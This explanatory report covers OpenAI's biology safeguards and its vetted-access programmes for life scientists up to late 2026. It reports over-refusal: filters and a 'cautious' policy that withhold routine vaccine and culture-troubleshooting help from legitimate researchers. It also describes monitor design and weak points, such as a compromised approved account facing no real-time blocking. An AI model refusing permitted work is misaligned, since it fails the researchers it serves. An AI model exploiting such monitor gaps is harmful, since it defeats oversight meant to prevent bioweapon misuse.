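# Vetted Access for Life-Science Researchers under OpenAI's Biology Safeguards

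## What does OpenAI block in biology, and why does it affect scientists?

OpenAI's biology safeguards are the training, automated monitors and account rules that limit how much laboratory help the company's AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, give to the general public. They stop some requests that are plainly dangerous and others that are routine. For example, a virologist whose experiment with a respiratory virus has failed might ask ChatGPT what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a family of models that July, gives this kind of troubleshooting as its first example of restricted biological help.

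The answer would be equally useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. To make or test a vaccine against a respiratory virus, researchers often have to grow and maintain the virus or a weakened relative of it. Someone who wanted to spread the virus would have to grow it too. Their cultures would fail for the same reasons, and a correct diagnosis would help either of them fix the problem. The model receives only a few lines of text, which could be identical in both cases.

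OpenAI announced how it would handle such requests in June 2025, when its released models were still below the capability level that worried it. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described step-by-step instructions and wet-lab troubleshooting (help with hands-on work at the bench) as risky in the wrong hands. By default, OpenAI would therefore "intentionally err on the side of caution" with the general public. Its models would offer high-level insight that an expert could use but withhold the detail a novice would need. OpenAI also promised, in one sentence of the post, more helpful models for vetted institutions.

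OpenAI singles out troubleshooting because it hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker is learning to work in a wet lab, especially gaining the tacit knowledge that written protocols leave out and the skill of finding out why a step failed (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). It also supposes that an attacker would probably need tailored help with this repeatedly, across many steps. If so, the help most worth keeping from a novice attacker is close to the help a working biologist most wants, and it is hard to see how any rule about content alone could separate them. This is still a hypothesis, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how bioweapons are made.

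### The High capability level

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model has High capability in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The next grade up, Critical, is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI's policy is to hold back a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

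Press coverage described the novices less precisely. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the level soon, and referred to the novices as people with no scientific background.

The first model to receive the grade was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for the user, on 17 July 2025. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking followed on 7 August. OpenAI wrote in both the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the grade as a precaution. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that enough improvements that each looked minor would together push a model past it.

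The test results at the time explain the hesitation. In one test, models had to fix errors planted in 108 published laboratory protocols. ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. It beat the average human baseline on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, but so did the older GPT-4o, so that result was hardly evidence of a new danger. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring disciplines most, people who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

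OpenAI then tested the product with people who had backgrounds in science or engineering outside biology. They took quizzes about producing two known biological agents, using search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Average scores for the first biological agent were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and for the second they were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent had no large effect, but the study had the statistical power to detect only a large one. It also tested the safeguarded product, so it doesn't show how much an unguarded model could help a novice.

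Later scores leave less doubt, at least on written tests. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5.6 models had each passed three of the four tests it uses for the High level, with pass marks based on expert performance. One of these tests has 156 questions about protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. Its pass mark is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 48.4% for Astra. The models still fail the planted-errors test. All four tests are written, and a good written answer does not guarantee a working culture in the lab.

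By the end of September 2026, the High level covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. It also covered the August versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI made the everyday models in ChatGPT for free and paid accounts. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT-6 model, behind its High-level biology safeguards, and Astra scored below all four of the company's provisional thresholds for Critical. The restrictions, which began with a single agent product in July 2025, now affect ordinary ChatGPT users.

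### What counts as dangerous biology

OpenAI uses a taxonomy of biological content, with three main parts, to decide what a model may answer. The example below about DNA orders comes from OpenAI, and the other two are illustrations.

| Category | What it covers | Example | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to weapons work and is unlikely to have any legitimate use | A request to hide a DNA order from a supplier's safety screening | A refusal |
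| High-risk dual use | Meaningful help to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | A request for a method to keep a live vaccine virus stable in storage | A general answer without working detail |
| Low-risk dual use | Explanations and overviews that do not directly equip anyone for laboratory or computational work | A question about how vaccines produce immunity | An answer |

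The category in the middle row causes trouble for scientists. OpenAI knew this when it wrote the definition, which states that the category could include beneficial work on vaccines, pharmaceuticals and therapies. A filter can block a vaccine researcher without making a mistake, because the written policy restricts much of that researcher's work.

Taken literally, the definition is extremely wide. It covers even ordinary laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, which replicate themselves and which molecular biologists modify and grow every day. The condition that the help be "meaningfully uplifting" narrows the category, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI's 2026 descriptions sound narrower in one respect, because they refer to training its models against high-risk workflows and research on dangerous agents. They are wider in another, because their examples of restricted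 help include work on toxins, which do not replicate. In 2025, the company acknowledged that experts do not fully agree on where the limits should lie. It said its policy leaned towards caution and was more likely to refuse harmless questions than to let hazardous answers through.

Filling a prompt with accurate virology does not obviously help either, because OpenAI built the taxonomy from a threat model that includes skilled users. That threat model has two routes to harm. A novice could use the AI model to acquire or create a known threat and deploy it, or the AI model could directly assist someone who is already skilled. The second route lies outside the definition of High, but outside specialists raised it and OpenAI decided to guard against it as well.

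### The safeguards, in order

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained both ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking to refuse all requests for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also changed how its models respond to risky requests. It had trained earlier models either to help or to refuse outright, depending on the prompt. OpenAI considered this approach unreliable when users disguise their purpose, and poorly suited to biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not be. Its replacement, safe completions, trains the model to focus on whether its output is safe instead of classifying the user's intent, and to be as helpful as the policy permits. If asked about the failed virus culture, a model trained this way would explain in general terms why such cultures fail but leave out the specific changes that would fix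 this one.

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking was substantially more helpful overall than its predecessor o3, which was trained to refuse, and also safer, especially on dual-use prompts. That seems a real improvement for a student, who may want only a general explanation, but a virologist with ten years of lab experience probably already has that general knowledge.

In OpenAI's tests, training alone led gpt-5-thinking to respond safely to 92.1% of difficult prompts from specialists with relevant PhDs who had been trying to extract forbidden material. The next layer, a pair of automated monitors outside the model, is meant to catch the remaining failures.

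The first monitor is a fast topical classifier that, for biology, checks only whether a passage concerns the subject. If it does, the passage goes to the reasoning monitor, a second model that determines which part of the taxonomy the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. In the 2025 design, this two-stage system ran on all traffic to the covered models, checking the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools, and the final answer in each turn of a conversation. OpenAI has kept the two stages for its 2026 models, with a specially trained "safety reasoner" in the second. The company set the original monitors to miss as little as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block safe requests.

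OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and kept them in GPT-6 Astra. These classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text before it reaches the user, runs a separate check, and then resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI reserves this mechanism for higher-risk uses. It also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary in high-risk situations, where the model withholds detail on a wider range of dual-use questions. OpenAI says the stricter setting is for users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk.

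OpenAI monitors users' accounts as well as the model's answers because it expects that an attacker would have to keep probing for weeks or months, which gives reviewers time to notice. Automated systems scan conversations for signs that somebody is trying to create a biological threat, and human reviewers with relevant expertise examine suspicious accounts. OpenAI bans offenders and, in extreme cases, may inform the police.

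OpenAI tested this process by sending two days of traffic from people it had hired to attack its safeguards through the enforcement system. Staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. The test is good evidence that the system can identify people who push hard for hazardous material, but it shows little about how reviewers would treat a scientist who asks many worrying questions for a legitimate project.

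By 2026 the penalties had become more graduated. OpenAI may add monitoring, move an account to stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Dual-use questions can also lead to enforcement if they show signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation. Repeated attempts to get practical help beyond the policy boundary count towards such a pattern, so a researcher who keeps rephrasing a blocked question could presumably appear to be escalating. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" in a field where so much is dual use.

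### Rules for software built on OpenAI's models

Many scientists use these models through other companies' products, which connect to OpenAI through its application programming interface (API). OpenAI may not know who typed a question into one of these products. With GPT-5, it introduced safety_identifier, a field in which the developer supplies a stable code for each end user. In its developer guide, OpenAI advises creating the code by scrambling the user's email address or internal user name, so that OpenAI can track one person's requests without learning who the person is.

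The field is optional, but including identifiers lets OpenAI act against one user without affecting the others. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. The guide still describes this penalty in terms of GPT-5, but its sample code calls a GPT-6.1 model, so the same rules presumably apply to newer models.

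That user can face two consequences. In the milder case, OpenAI withholds the response while it runs further checks, and no text appears if the checks fail. If OpenAI is highly confident that there was a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and every later request under it returns an "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI writes that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a biologist blocked by mistake would depend on the software's maker to find some other remedy.

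Some API customers have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps none of the generated text. OpenAI still screens that text for hazardous biology and can act on what it finds.

### One request, from question to block

A researcher at a small vaccine company might ask GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT, why a weakened respiratory virus no longer grows well in the company's cells, then paste in the protocol and ask for a corrected version.

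The topical classifier identifies the message as biology and passes it to the reasoning monitor, which must place it in the taxonomy. The request closely fits the high-risk dual-use category because it concerns growing a self-replicating agent and the corrected protocol would be practical help. The monitor's decision may take into account that the virus is weakened and intended for a vaccine, but the category explicitly includes vaccine work. The system can block the request at this point, based on the question alone.

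If it does not, Astra starts to compose an answer. Its training should lead it to give a safe completion, which lists the usual reasons a culture fails but does not correct the protocol. This is the mildest outcome, and perhaps the hardest to recognise as a restriction, because the researcher still gets an answer, though a vague one. If the model starts writing the corrected steps anyway, the activation classifiers may pause the text for a check. The reasoning monitor also assesses what the model has written and blocks the answer if it finds high-risk help. One such block probably means little for the account, but a long series could lead to a closer automated review, and then a human one.

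According to OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a response may take longer than usual while a check runs. The response then continues, or the product does not show the content. OpenAI also says that a notice about an additional check does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation.

OpenAI advises biologists whose requests are stopped to try again with a narrower question. It recommends that they focus on safety, prevention, analysis or risk mitigation, and leave out procedural details that the purpose does not require. That may work for someone who wanted an overview and pasted in too much, but the researcher with the failing culture is asking about the procedural details themselves. OpenAI also cautions that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

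A user who thinks a block was a mistake can mark the response with a thumbs-down. If the system keeps blocking clearly harmless or authorised work, the user can write to OpenAI's support staff with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task, leaving out anything confidential. OpenAI's developer guide refers researchers whose work depends on the restricted answers themselves to the company's special access programme for the life sciences.

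## What has OpenAI offered vetted scientists since 2025?

At first, OpenAI offered vetted scientists only a promise. In a June 2025 post, it spoke of "maximally helpful models" and of partnerships on diagnostics, countermeasures and new testing methods, but gave no date and no way to apply. OpenAI had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on several released models, including o3, so a biologist could run into the restrictions that summer without being able to ask for an exception.

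The ChatGPT agent system card mentioned a trusted access program in July 2025, and the GPT-5 system card named it the Life Science Research Special Access Program in August. According to OpenAI's help page of the same name, selected institutions that already had a service agreement could ask their OpenAI account representative for an application. For approved institutions, OpenAI's models could answer dual-use questions in more detail than they do for the public. The models would still block anything associated with weaponization "or other acute risks", a phrase the page does not define.

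With this access, the virologist whose culture keeps failing could presumably have received a corrected protocol instead of a list of common causes. But it is unclear how much of the programme existed in 2025. OpenAI was still updating the help page in late 2026, and on it the company describes itself as "building" the programme and, two paragraphs later, as granting access to it. OpenAI has not disclosed when it admitted the first institution or how many it has admitted since.

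### A separate model for biology

On 16 April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), at first only qualified customers in the United States with an Enterprise contract, OpenAI's agreement for large organisations, could use it. It was available in ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other multi-step work. OpenAI said it was working with Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, among others.

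This was a research preview, and OpenAI warned applicants on its *Request access* form that it might turn them away for now and reconsider later. Applicants had to show a beneficial purpose, good governance and secure systems. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences product, said the limits were a way to get the most use from the model while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

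OpenAI described the controls on customers in the April post but did not explain what the model would refuse until June, with the next version.

On the same day, OpenAI released a free Life Sciences research plugin for Codex that any user, vetted or not, could run with a mainline model. The plugin connects the model to more than 50 public databases and biology tools, which makes it easier to look up a protein structure or search the literature, but the standard safeguards still apply. It would have helped the small vaccine company with the failing culture find papers about its virus, but would not have given it any more help with growing the virus.

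### Rosalind Biodefense and the June action plan

Six weeks later, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to people working on defences against biological threats. It announced this arrangement, Rosalind Biodefense, on 29 May, along with access for governments. The two arrangements differ in who pays and what the work is for.

OpenAI sponsors outside developers' access to GPT-Rosalind and gives them support at launch. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invited qualified applicants worldwide, including academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and companies with a public mission. OpenAI wanted projects on subjects such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and screening DNA orders. Developers can apply with a finished application that would benefit from GPT-Rosalind or, according to the programme's page, with a plan for a new one.

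One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems that screen synthetic DNA orders. Ordinary screening compares an order with known dangerous sequences. Fourth Eon tries to predict what the ordered DNA would do, so it can also catch harmful designs that don't resemble any known dangerous sequence. Its co-founder Gary Abel said the company was excited to test the model in this work, so it had no results to report at launch.

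OpenAI extended access to selected US agencies and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefense missions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies and was moving to bring in public-health agencies. Buntz also noted that a week earlier President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release, which left OpenAI to set its own terms for early government access in biology.

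The other partners named in May were mostly at an early stage too:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI could help its scientists interpret data and choose stronger candidates for medical countermeasures, alongside its own simulations and laboratory tests.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform that screens mutant enzymes, partly for therapies and partly to characterise emerging threats.
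- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, received access for its mission to produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. Its work included the Ebola outbreak then under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which involved a strain with no licensed vaccine.

OpenAI explained the reasoning behind these offers in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan dated 4 June 2026. It expects biological capabilities to keep spreading among AI developers whatever it does, so it wants to help trusted partners build strong defences before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm. This approach depends on defenders turning early access into working tools in time. OpenAI acknowledges that useful progress in biology also depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical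 systems, none of which a model supplies.

Trusted access is the first of the plan's five actions. The others are faster medical countermeasures, early warning systems, better diagnostics and response, and measurement of the effects. OpenAI proposes to widen access for government science and public-health teams, national laboratories, defence-science organisations, academic groups, companies and nonprofit biosecurity organisations. Each would accept controls on its users and some monitoring, and OpenAI could narrow or withdraw access if circumstances changed. Partners could use future life-science models as well as the current one. OpenAI also commits to keep supporting independent evaluations, including by giving access to biosecurity organisations and government AI institutes that test its models.

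Government Trusted Access, the plan's name for the public-sector route, has tighter terms. It covers bounded projects and authorised users, with strong data protection and expert review of the scientific output. A footnote in the plan also bars approved users from using the model to design, plan, optimise, conduct or troubleshoot dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in US Executive Order 14292. This is broadly work that could make a disease agent more harmful or easier to spread. Some scientists consider such experiments useful for anticipating pandemics, so the exclusion could also affect defensive work.

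The plan sets no target for the number of institutions and no deadline for admitting them. OpenAI says success should mean stronger institutions and faster, more effective responses, but without a target or deadline it will be hard to hold the company to the access part of the plan.

### Worldwide access, and then a price

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available outside the United States three months before its September announcement. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, from 3 June, announced that the preview was open to eligible organisations globally, with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk as the featured customer. It also introduced GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a new version built on GPT-5.5. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported the expansion the next day.

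OpenAI also removed an obstacle for smaller organisations by offering to manage a workspace for qualified organisations without an Enterprise account. From June, the small vaccine company could at least apply for the specialised model, wherever it was based, if it met the governance and security conditions.

On 11 September OpenAI took GPT-Rosalind out of research preview and announced that published prices would apply from 5 October. OpenAI charges by the token, a small unit of text, with separate rates for text sent to the model (input) and text it generates (output). OpenAI's listed API rates per million tokens are $5 for input and $25 for output for the GPT-5.5 versions of Rosalind, and $15 and $75 for the later GPT-6 version.

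A project that sent the model two million tokens of papers and data and received 200,000 tokens back would therefore cost $15 with a GPT-5.5 version of Rosalind and $45 with the GPT-6 version, before any discount for text the system has already stored. The same project would cost $6 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a mainline model. ChatGPT Enterprise customers on token-based contracts pay less for the newest version of Rosalind under a promotion that runs until at least 31 December 2026. OpenAI charges them $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as for GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT. Most organisations would probably find it harder to get approval than to pay these sums, which are small compared with the cost of a laboratory.

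By then OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two levels, described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses GPT-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and approval for Discovery does not carry over to it. OpenAI decides from the application which level an organisation qualifies for.

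The Research level includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, whose safety document OpenAI published on 30 October. A limited set of approved organisations can use the model in Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode, but not in ordinary chat. They need separate approval to use it through the API. During a two-week preview, it is off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and the organisation's administrators must enable it for approved users.

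Both levels cover internal work only, so a customer may not put GPT-Rosalind inside a product for outside users. This limit is in tension with Rosalind Biodefense, under which OpenAI wants developers to create products and tools for others to use. A developer might use the model to build a screening system that doesn't run the model. But it is unclear how, under the general rule, a developer could offer outside laboratories a system that needs GPT-Rosalind for every DNA order.

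### The route for mainline models

Biologists who find that ChatGPT withholds the useful part of an answer may need only permission to see it, not a specialised model. Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organisations in this position. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, offers vetted organisations OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work and directs those that need the most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind.

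OpenAI has not said when this route opened. The form refers to GPT-Rosalind, so its current wording can't be older than April 2026. In its April launch post, OpenAI discussed how scientists could get more from mainline models but did not mention this route, which is weak evidence that the route opened later.

The approved uses include developing vaccines and therapies, public-health work, genomics, laboratory research support, regulatory work, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would presumably cover an investor's assessment of a biotechnology company. An organisation may use its access only for the activities in its own approved application, and it must agree to supervise its users and report misuse.

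The new route requires less of an existing relationship with OpenAI than the Special Access Program. Applicants can fill in the form without an OpenAI organisation number, and OpenAI's standard services agreement covers those without a signed contract. The vaccine company would no longer need an account representative to get an application.

OpenAI does not specify on the form which restrictions it lifts for approved organisations, which of its mainline models are included, or whether the reasoning monitor stops blocking dual-use answers. It is also unclear whether this route replaces the Special Access Program or runs beside it. On its help page for the older programme, OpenAI promises more detailed dual-use responses, so the newer one probably offers something similar. Still, applicants have to agree to the terms without a public description of what will change.

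### Loosening a general model and gating a special one

OpenAI has two ways to give a scientist more help. It can loosen the safeguards on a general model, as the Special Access Program does, so that the scientist sees answers the model can already write but OpenAI withholds from the public. It can also train a model to be better at biology and restrict who may use it, which is usually called gating. A gated model could in principle still have strict filters, and a model with loose filters need not be especially good at biology.

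GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has restricted access and looser safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company further trained GPT-5.5 on material for beneficial life-science work and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weaponization. But OpenAI chose not to use automated monitors that block answers in real time, so the reasoning monitor that could stop the vaccine researcher's question in ChatGPT would not block it here.

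OpenAI describes vetting and responsible deployment as the primary safeguard for this model. Automated classifiers still scan for signs of misuse, and specialists may later review high-risk activity, taking into account the customer's approved work. OpenAI can then ask for an explanation, restrict access or withdraw it.

The added capability was modest in comparison. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test with real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and it did worse on virology questions than GPT-5.5 Pro, the mainline model running with roughly ten times as much computation. For a virologist in June 2026, the absence of those filters probably helped more than the extra training.

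OpenAI's mainline models have since moved on to GPT-6, while Discovery customers still have a model built on GPT-5.5. Its specialised training may keep it ahead on some tasks, but a gated model can fall behind the public ones if OpenAI updates it more slowly. Its main attraction would then be the questions it is allowed to answer, and OpenAI has not published the limits for Discovery. The June system card is not a reliable description of Discovery, which has its own safeguards, or of the GPT-6 version, which OpenAI covers in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The addendum has separate sections on safeguards and adds tests closer to virology, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

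The two approaches also carry different risks. When OpenAI loosens a mainline model for a few customers, the public version still has the same abilities behind its filters, so anyone who defeats those filters gets close to what the vetted customers have. Gating keeps any extra ability away from people without an approved account. Under the June design, however, someone who took over an approved account would face no real-time blocking, only the model's own refusals, until a reviewer noticed.

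### The tiers at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, what a biologist could get from OpenAI depended mainly on the employer's standing with the company.

| Tier | Who can have it | What they receive | What stays off limits | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Anyone | Mainline models with standard safeguards; Rosalind Workbench, a set of research tools | Weaponization help, and working detail on high-risk dual-use biology | Details that could help people get round the safeguards |
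| Vetted user of mainline models | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Mainline models for approved uses | Not specified for this route; the Special Access Program still blocks weaponization and "other acute risks" | The restrictions lifted, the opening date and the number approved |
| GPT-Rosalind customer | Eligible organisations worldwide; academic labs at US universities | Discovery or Research level, for internal work | Weaponization help, according to the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5; use in outside products | What Discovery's own safeguards block, and the number of customers |
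| Biodefense partner | Qualified developers worldwide; selected US government and allied bodies | GPT-Rosalind, with sponsored access for developers | Weaponization help; dangerous gain-of-function research | The number of partners, and which level of GPT-Rosalind they use |

Rosalind Workbench is a workspace with data viewers and guided workflows, at first mainly for analysing genetic sequencing data. OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes it as a research preview. Despite its name, it belongs in the first row because people can use it without access to GPT-Rosalind. A scientist using the workspace may therefore still be working with an ordinary model under the standard safeguards.

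### Academic labs and individual scientists

OpenAI's offers up to September suited companies and large institutions better than small academic labs. On 15 October, OpenAI addressed part of this gap with the Rosalind Academic Plan. The plan, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, gives eligible labs sponsored access to the model and its tools. The principal investigator (the scientist who runs the lab) or a designated lead applies on the lab's behalf. The plan is open to labs at US universities and does not include API access or credits. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the lab has to go through that agreement instead.

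Approval covers only the lab or workspace that applied. Colleagues outside it have to apply separately, even if they share the same university email domain. Labs outside the United States need an institutional agreement.

This is the closest OpenAI comes to offering access to individuals. A single professor can now start an application, but OpenAI still grants approval to the lab, and students and postdoctoral researchers depend on the person in charge. The form for mainline models also requires applicants to be affiliated with an organisation and authorised to apply on its behalf. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had announced no biology access for scientists acting on their own, such as consultants or researchers between jobs.

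A much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, accepts individuals, but it offers them an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. It began as a pilot in July, and on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it was expanding the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers worldwide. The next round offered 50,000 grants on a first-come, first-served basis from 23 November. Each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators free use of ChatGPT Plus. It does not include GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI announced no change to the biology safeguards for recipients, so a virologist with a grant could expect the same vague answer about the failing culture.

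OpenAI has named some customers and partners but has not published total applications, approvals, refusals or active users for any of its biology access programmes. The 200,000 places are not a count of vetted biologists.

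## Who qualifies, and how does OpenAI check them?

OpenAI approves organisations for trusted access, and it judges them mainly by what they do and how well they control their own staff and accounts. Biologists cannot qualify on their scientific record alone. The criteria on OpenAI's two main forms, one for GPT-Rosalind and one for mainline models, do not include a degree, a publication record or laboratory experience.

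The Special Access Program is the oldest of the schemes and has the vaguest criteria. OpenAI considers "a range of governance and safety indicators", including an institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It does not name the other indicators or set a standard that an institution must meet. A university department with excellent biosafety but a password shared by ten people could not tell from the page how OpenAI would weigh one against the other. OpenAI has revised the page since 2025, so the first applicants may have seen different wording.

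In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written soon after the agent's launch, Teran praised OpenAI's precautions but asked what vetting would give qualified researchers suitable access while keeping security tight. Teran is a consultant to the biosecurity programme of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

On the 2026 forms, OpenAI is far more specific about staff and accounts than it was for the older programme, but less specific about laboratories. OpenAI names biosafety controls for the older programme, but neither of the main 2026 forms lists them among its criteria. OpenAI may still ask about them during a review. The shift makes some sense because OpenAI is giving the customer an account, which a thief or a rogue employee would misuse whether or not the laboratory was well run.

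### GPT-Rosalind's three principles

Since launching GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, OpenAI has assessed applicants for the model against three principles: beneficial use, strong governance and safety oversight, and controlled access and security.

The first principle requires an organisation to be doing legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's examples are advances in biomedical science, better public health and stronger biodefence. Its reviewers also look for a credible use for the model, so a real research company with only a vague plan could presumably fail. OpenAI does not define "clear public benefit", and most drug developers could probably claim it. The principle seems better suited to turning away people with no scientific reason to apply than to ranking the scientists who apply.

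Governance covers what happens inside the organisation after approval. The applicant needs clear processes for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own people, and a named individual accountable for safety and oversight. Colleagues can see bench work that OpenAI can't, because OpenAI sees only the text that passes through its models. If a technician notices that a co-worker on a cancer project keeps asking about an unrelated pathogen, they need somewhere to report it, and someone has to be responsible for acting on the report.

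The third principle restricts accounts to people with a defined, approved need to use the model. The organisation must give each person the fewest permissions their job requires (least-privilege access) and remove those permissions promptly when the need ends. For example, a company with 300 employees might enable GPT-Rosalind for only twelve biologists and remove a biologist's access on the day they leave.

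OpenAI tells administrators of Enterprise workspaces to keep the model off for ordinary members and turn it on through a special role for approved users. But a user can hold several roles, and one that grants access overrides another that denies it. An administrator who forgot about an old role that grants access could let unapproved users reach the model.

### The checks before and after approval

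The person who submits the GPT-Rosalind form must then complete a short identity check with a government ID and provide basic information about the business, so OpenAI does not rely only on the applicant's description of itself.

OpenAI also puts applicants outside government through business verification and what it calls compliance screening. It wants to confirm that they are genuine and to keep out fraudulent organisations and those it could not hold to account. A shell company with a convincing website but no laboratory would be one example. OpenAI does not explain what the compliance screening involves, but in other industries such screening usually includes checking sanctions lists.

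OpenAI's instructions from November 2026 set out the order of events for institutions:

1. A verified member of the organisation, with authority to represent it, signs in and completes the organisational verification.
2. The applicant describes the research and the intended use of the model, and reviews the options for handling data.
3. OpenAI reviews the application and decides whether the organisation qualifies for the Discovery or the Research level.
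4. A verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms, acknowledges the prices and authorises activation.

A scientist without administrator rights can start an application but cannot finish it alone. The ID check covers the person who applies, and the instructions include no similar check for each scientist who will use the model. OpenAI leaves the customer to decide which employees are trustworthy, but it requires approved customers to train new users and maintain insider-risk controls, which are precautions against harm by people with legitimate access.

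OpenAI has not published what extra evidence it wants from a Discovery customer that applies for the Research level. This information would probably help a scientist choosing between the two levels more than any of the published criteria.

Developers who want sponsored access through Rosalind Biodefense fill out a form more like a grant application. OpenAI asks who will take part, what they will do, when and where, what it will cost and how they will share the results. The form has separate sections on responsible use and biosecurity, on security and access, and on the team's readiness. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for wide public benefit and sharing, which would suit a public-health institute better than a company protecting a patent.

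Vetting continues after approval. In its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI says it watches for lapses in a customer's access controls, unresolved security concerns, and material changes in the purpose of the work or the people doing it. OpenAI can require the customer to fix security or governance problems.

### The contract for mainline models

Organisations that need only mainline models with fewer restrictions apply through Trusted Access for Biology Research. Most of the detail is in the contract, but OpenAI first lists four conditions. The application must be accurate and complete. The applicant must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must be willing to supply more documents before approval and for as long as it has access.

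The mission condition tests whether a request is plausible given what the organization does. OpenAI would expect a vaccine institute to ask about growing viruses, but it would need an explanation if an accounting firm asked the same question.

The contract limits researchers to approved activities, so that an applicant can't gain access with an innocuous project and then use it for something else. Honest scientists could also breach this limit, because their projects often change direction. A team approved to analyse tumour genomes might find a viral sequence in its data and want to grow the virus. It would be safer for the team to write to OpenAI first.

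To support that limit, the customer warrants that everything on the form is true "in all respects" and must tell OpenAI in writing about material changes. A false statement or a failure to report such a change counts as a material breach of both the biology terms and the customer's main agreement with OpenAI, so a careless answer could put the organisation's other OpenAI services at risk. The person who signs must also confirm that they made a diligent inquiry and obtained every internal approval, which makes it harder for one scientist to enrol a whole company without its knowledge.

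Several terms deal with people inside the organisation:

- **Misconduct channels.** The customer confirms that it has misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as an anonymous line or protection for whistleblowers. These help colleagues raise a suspicion without fear of the person they suspect.
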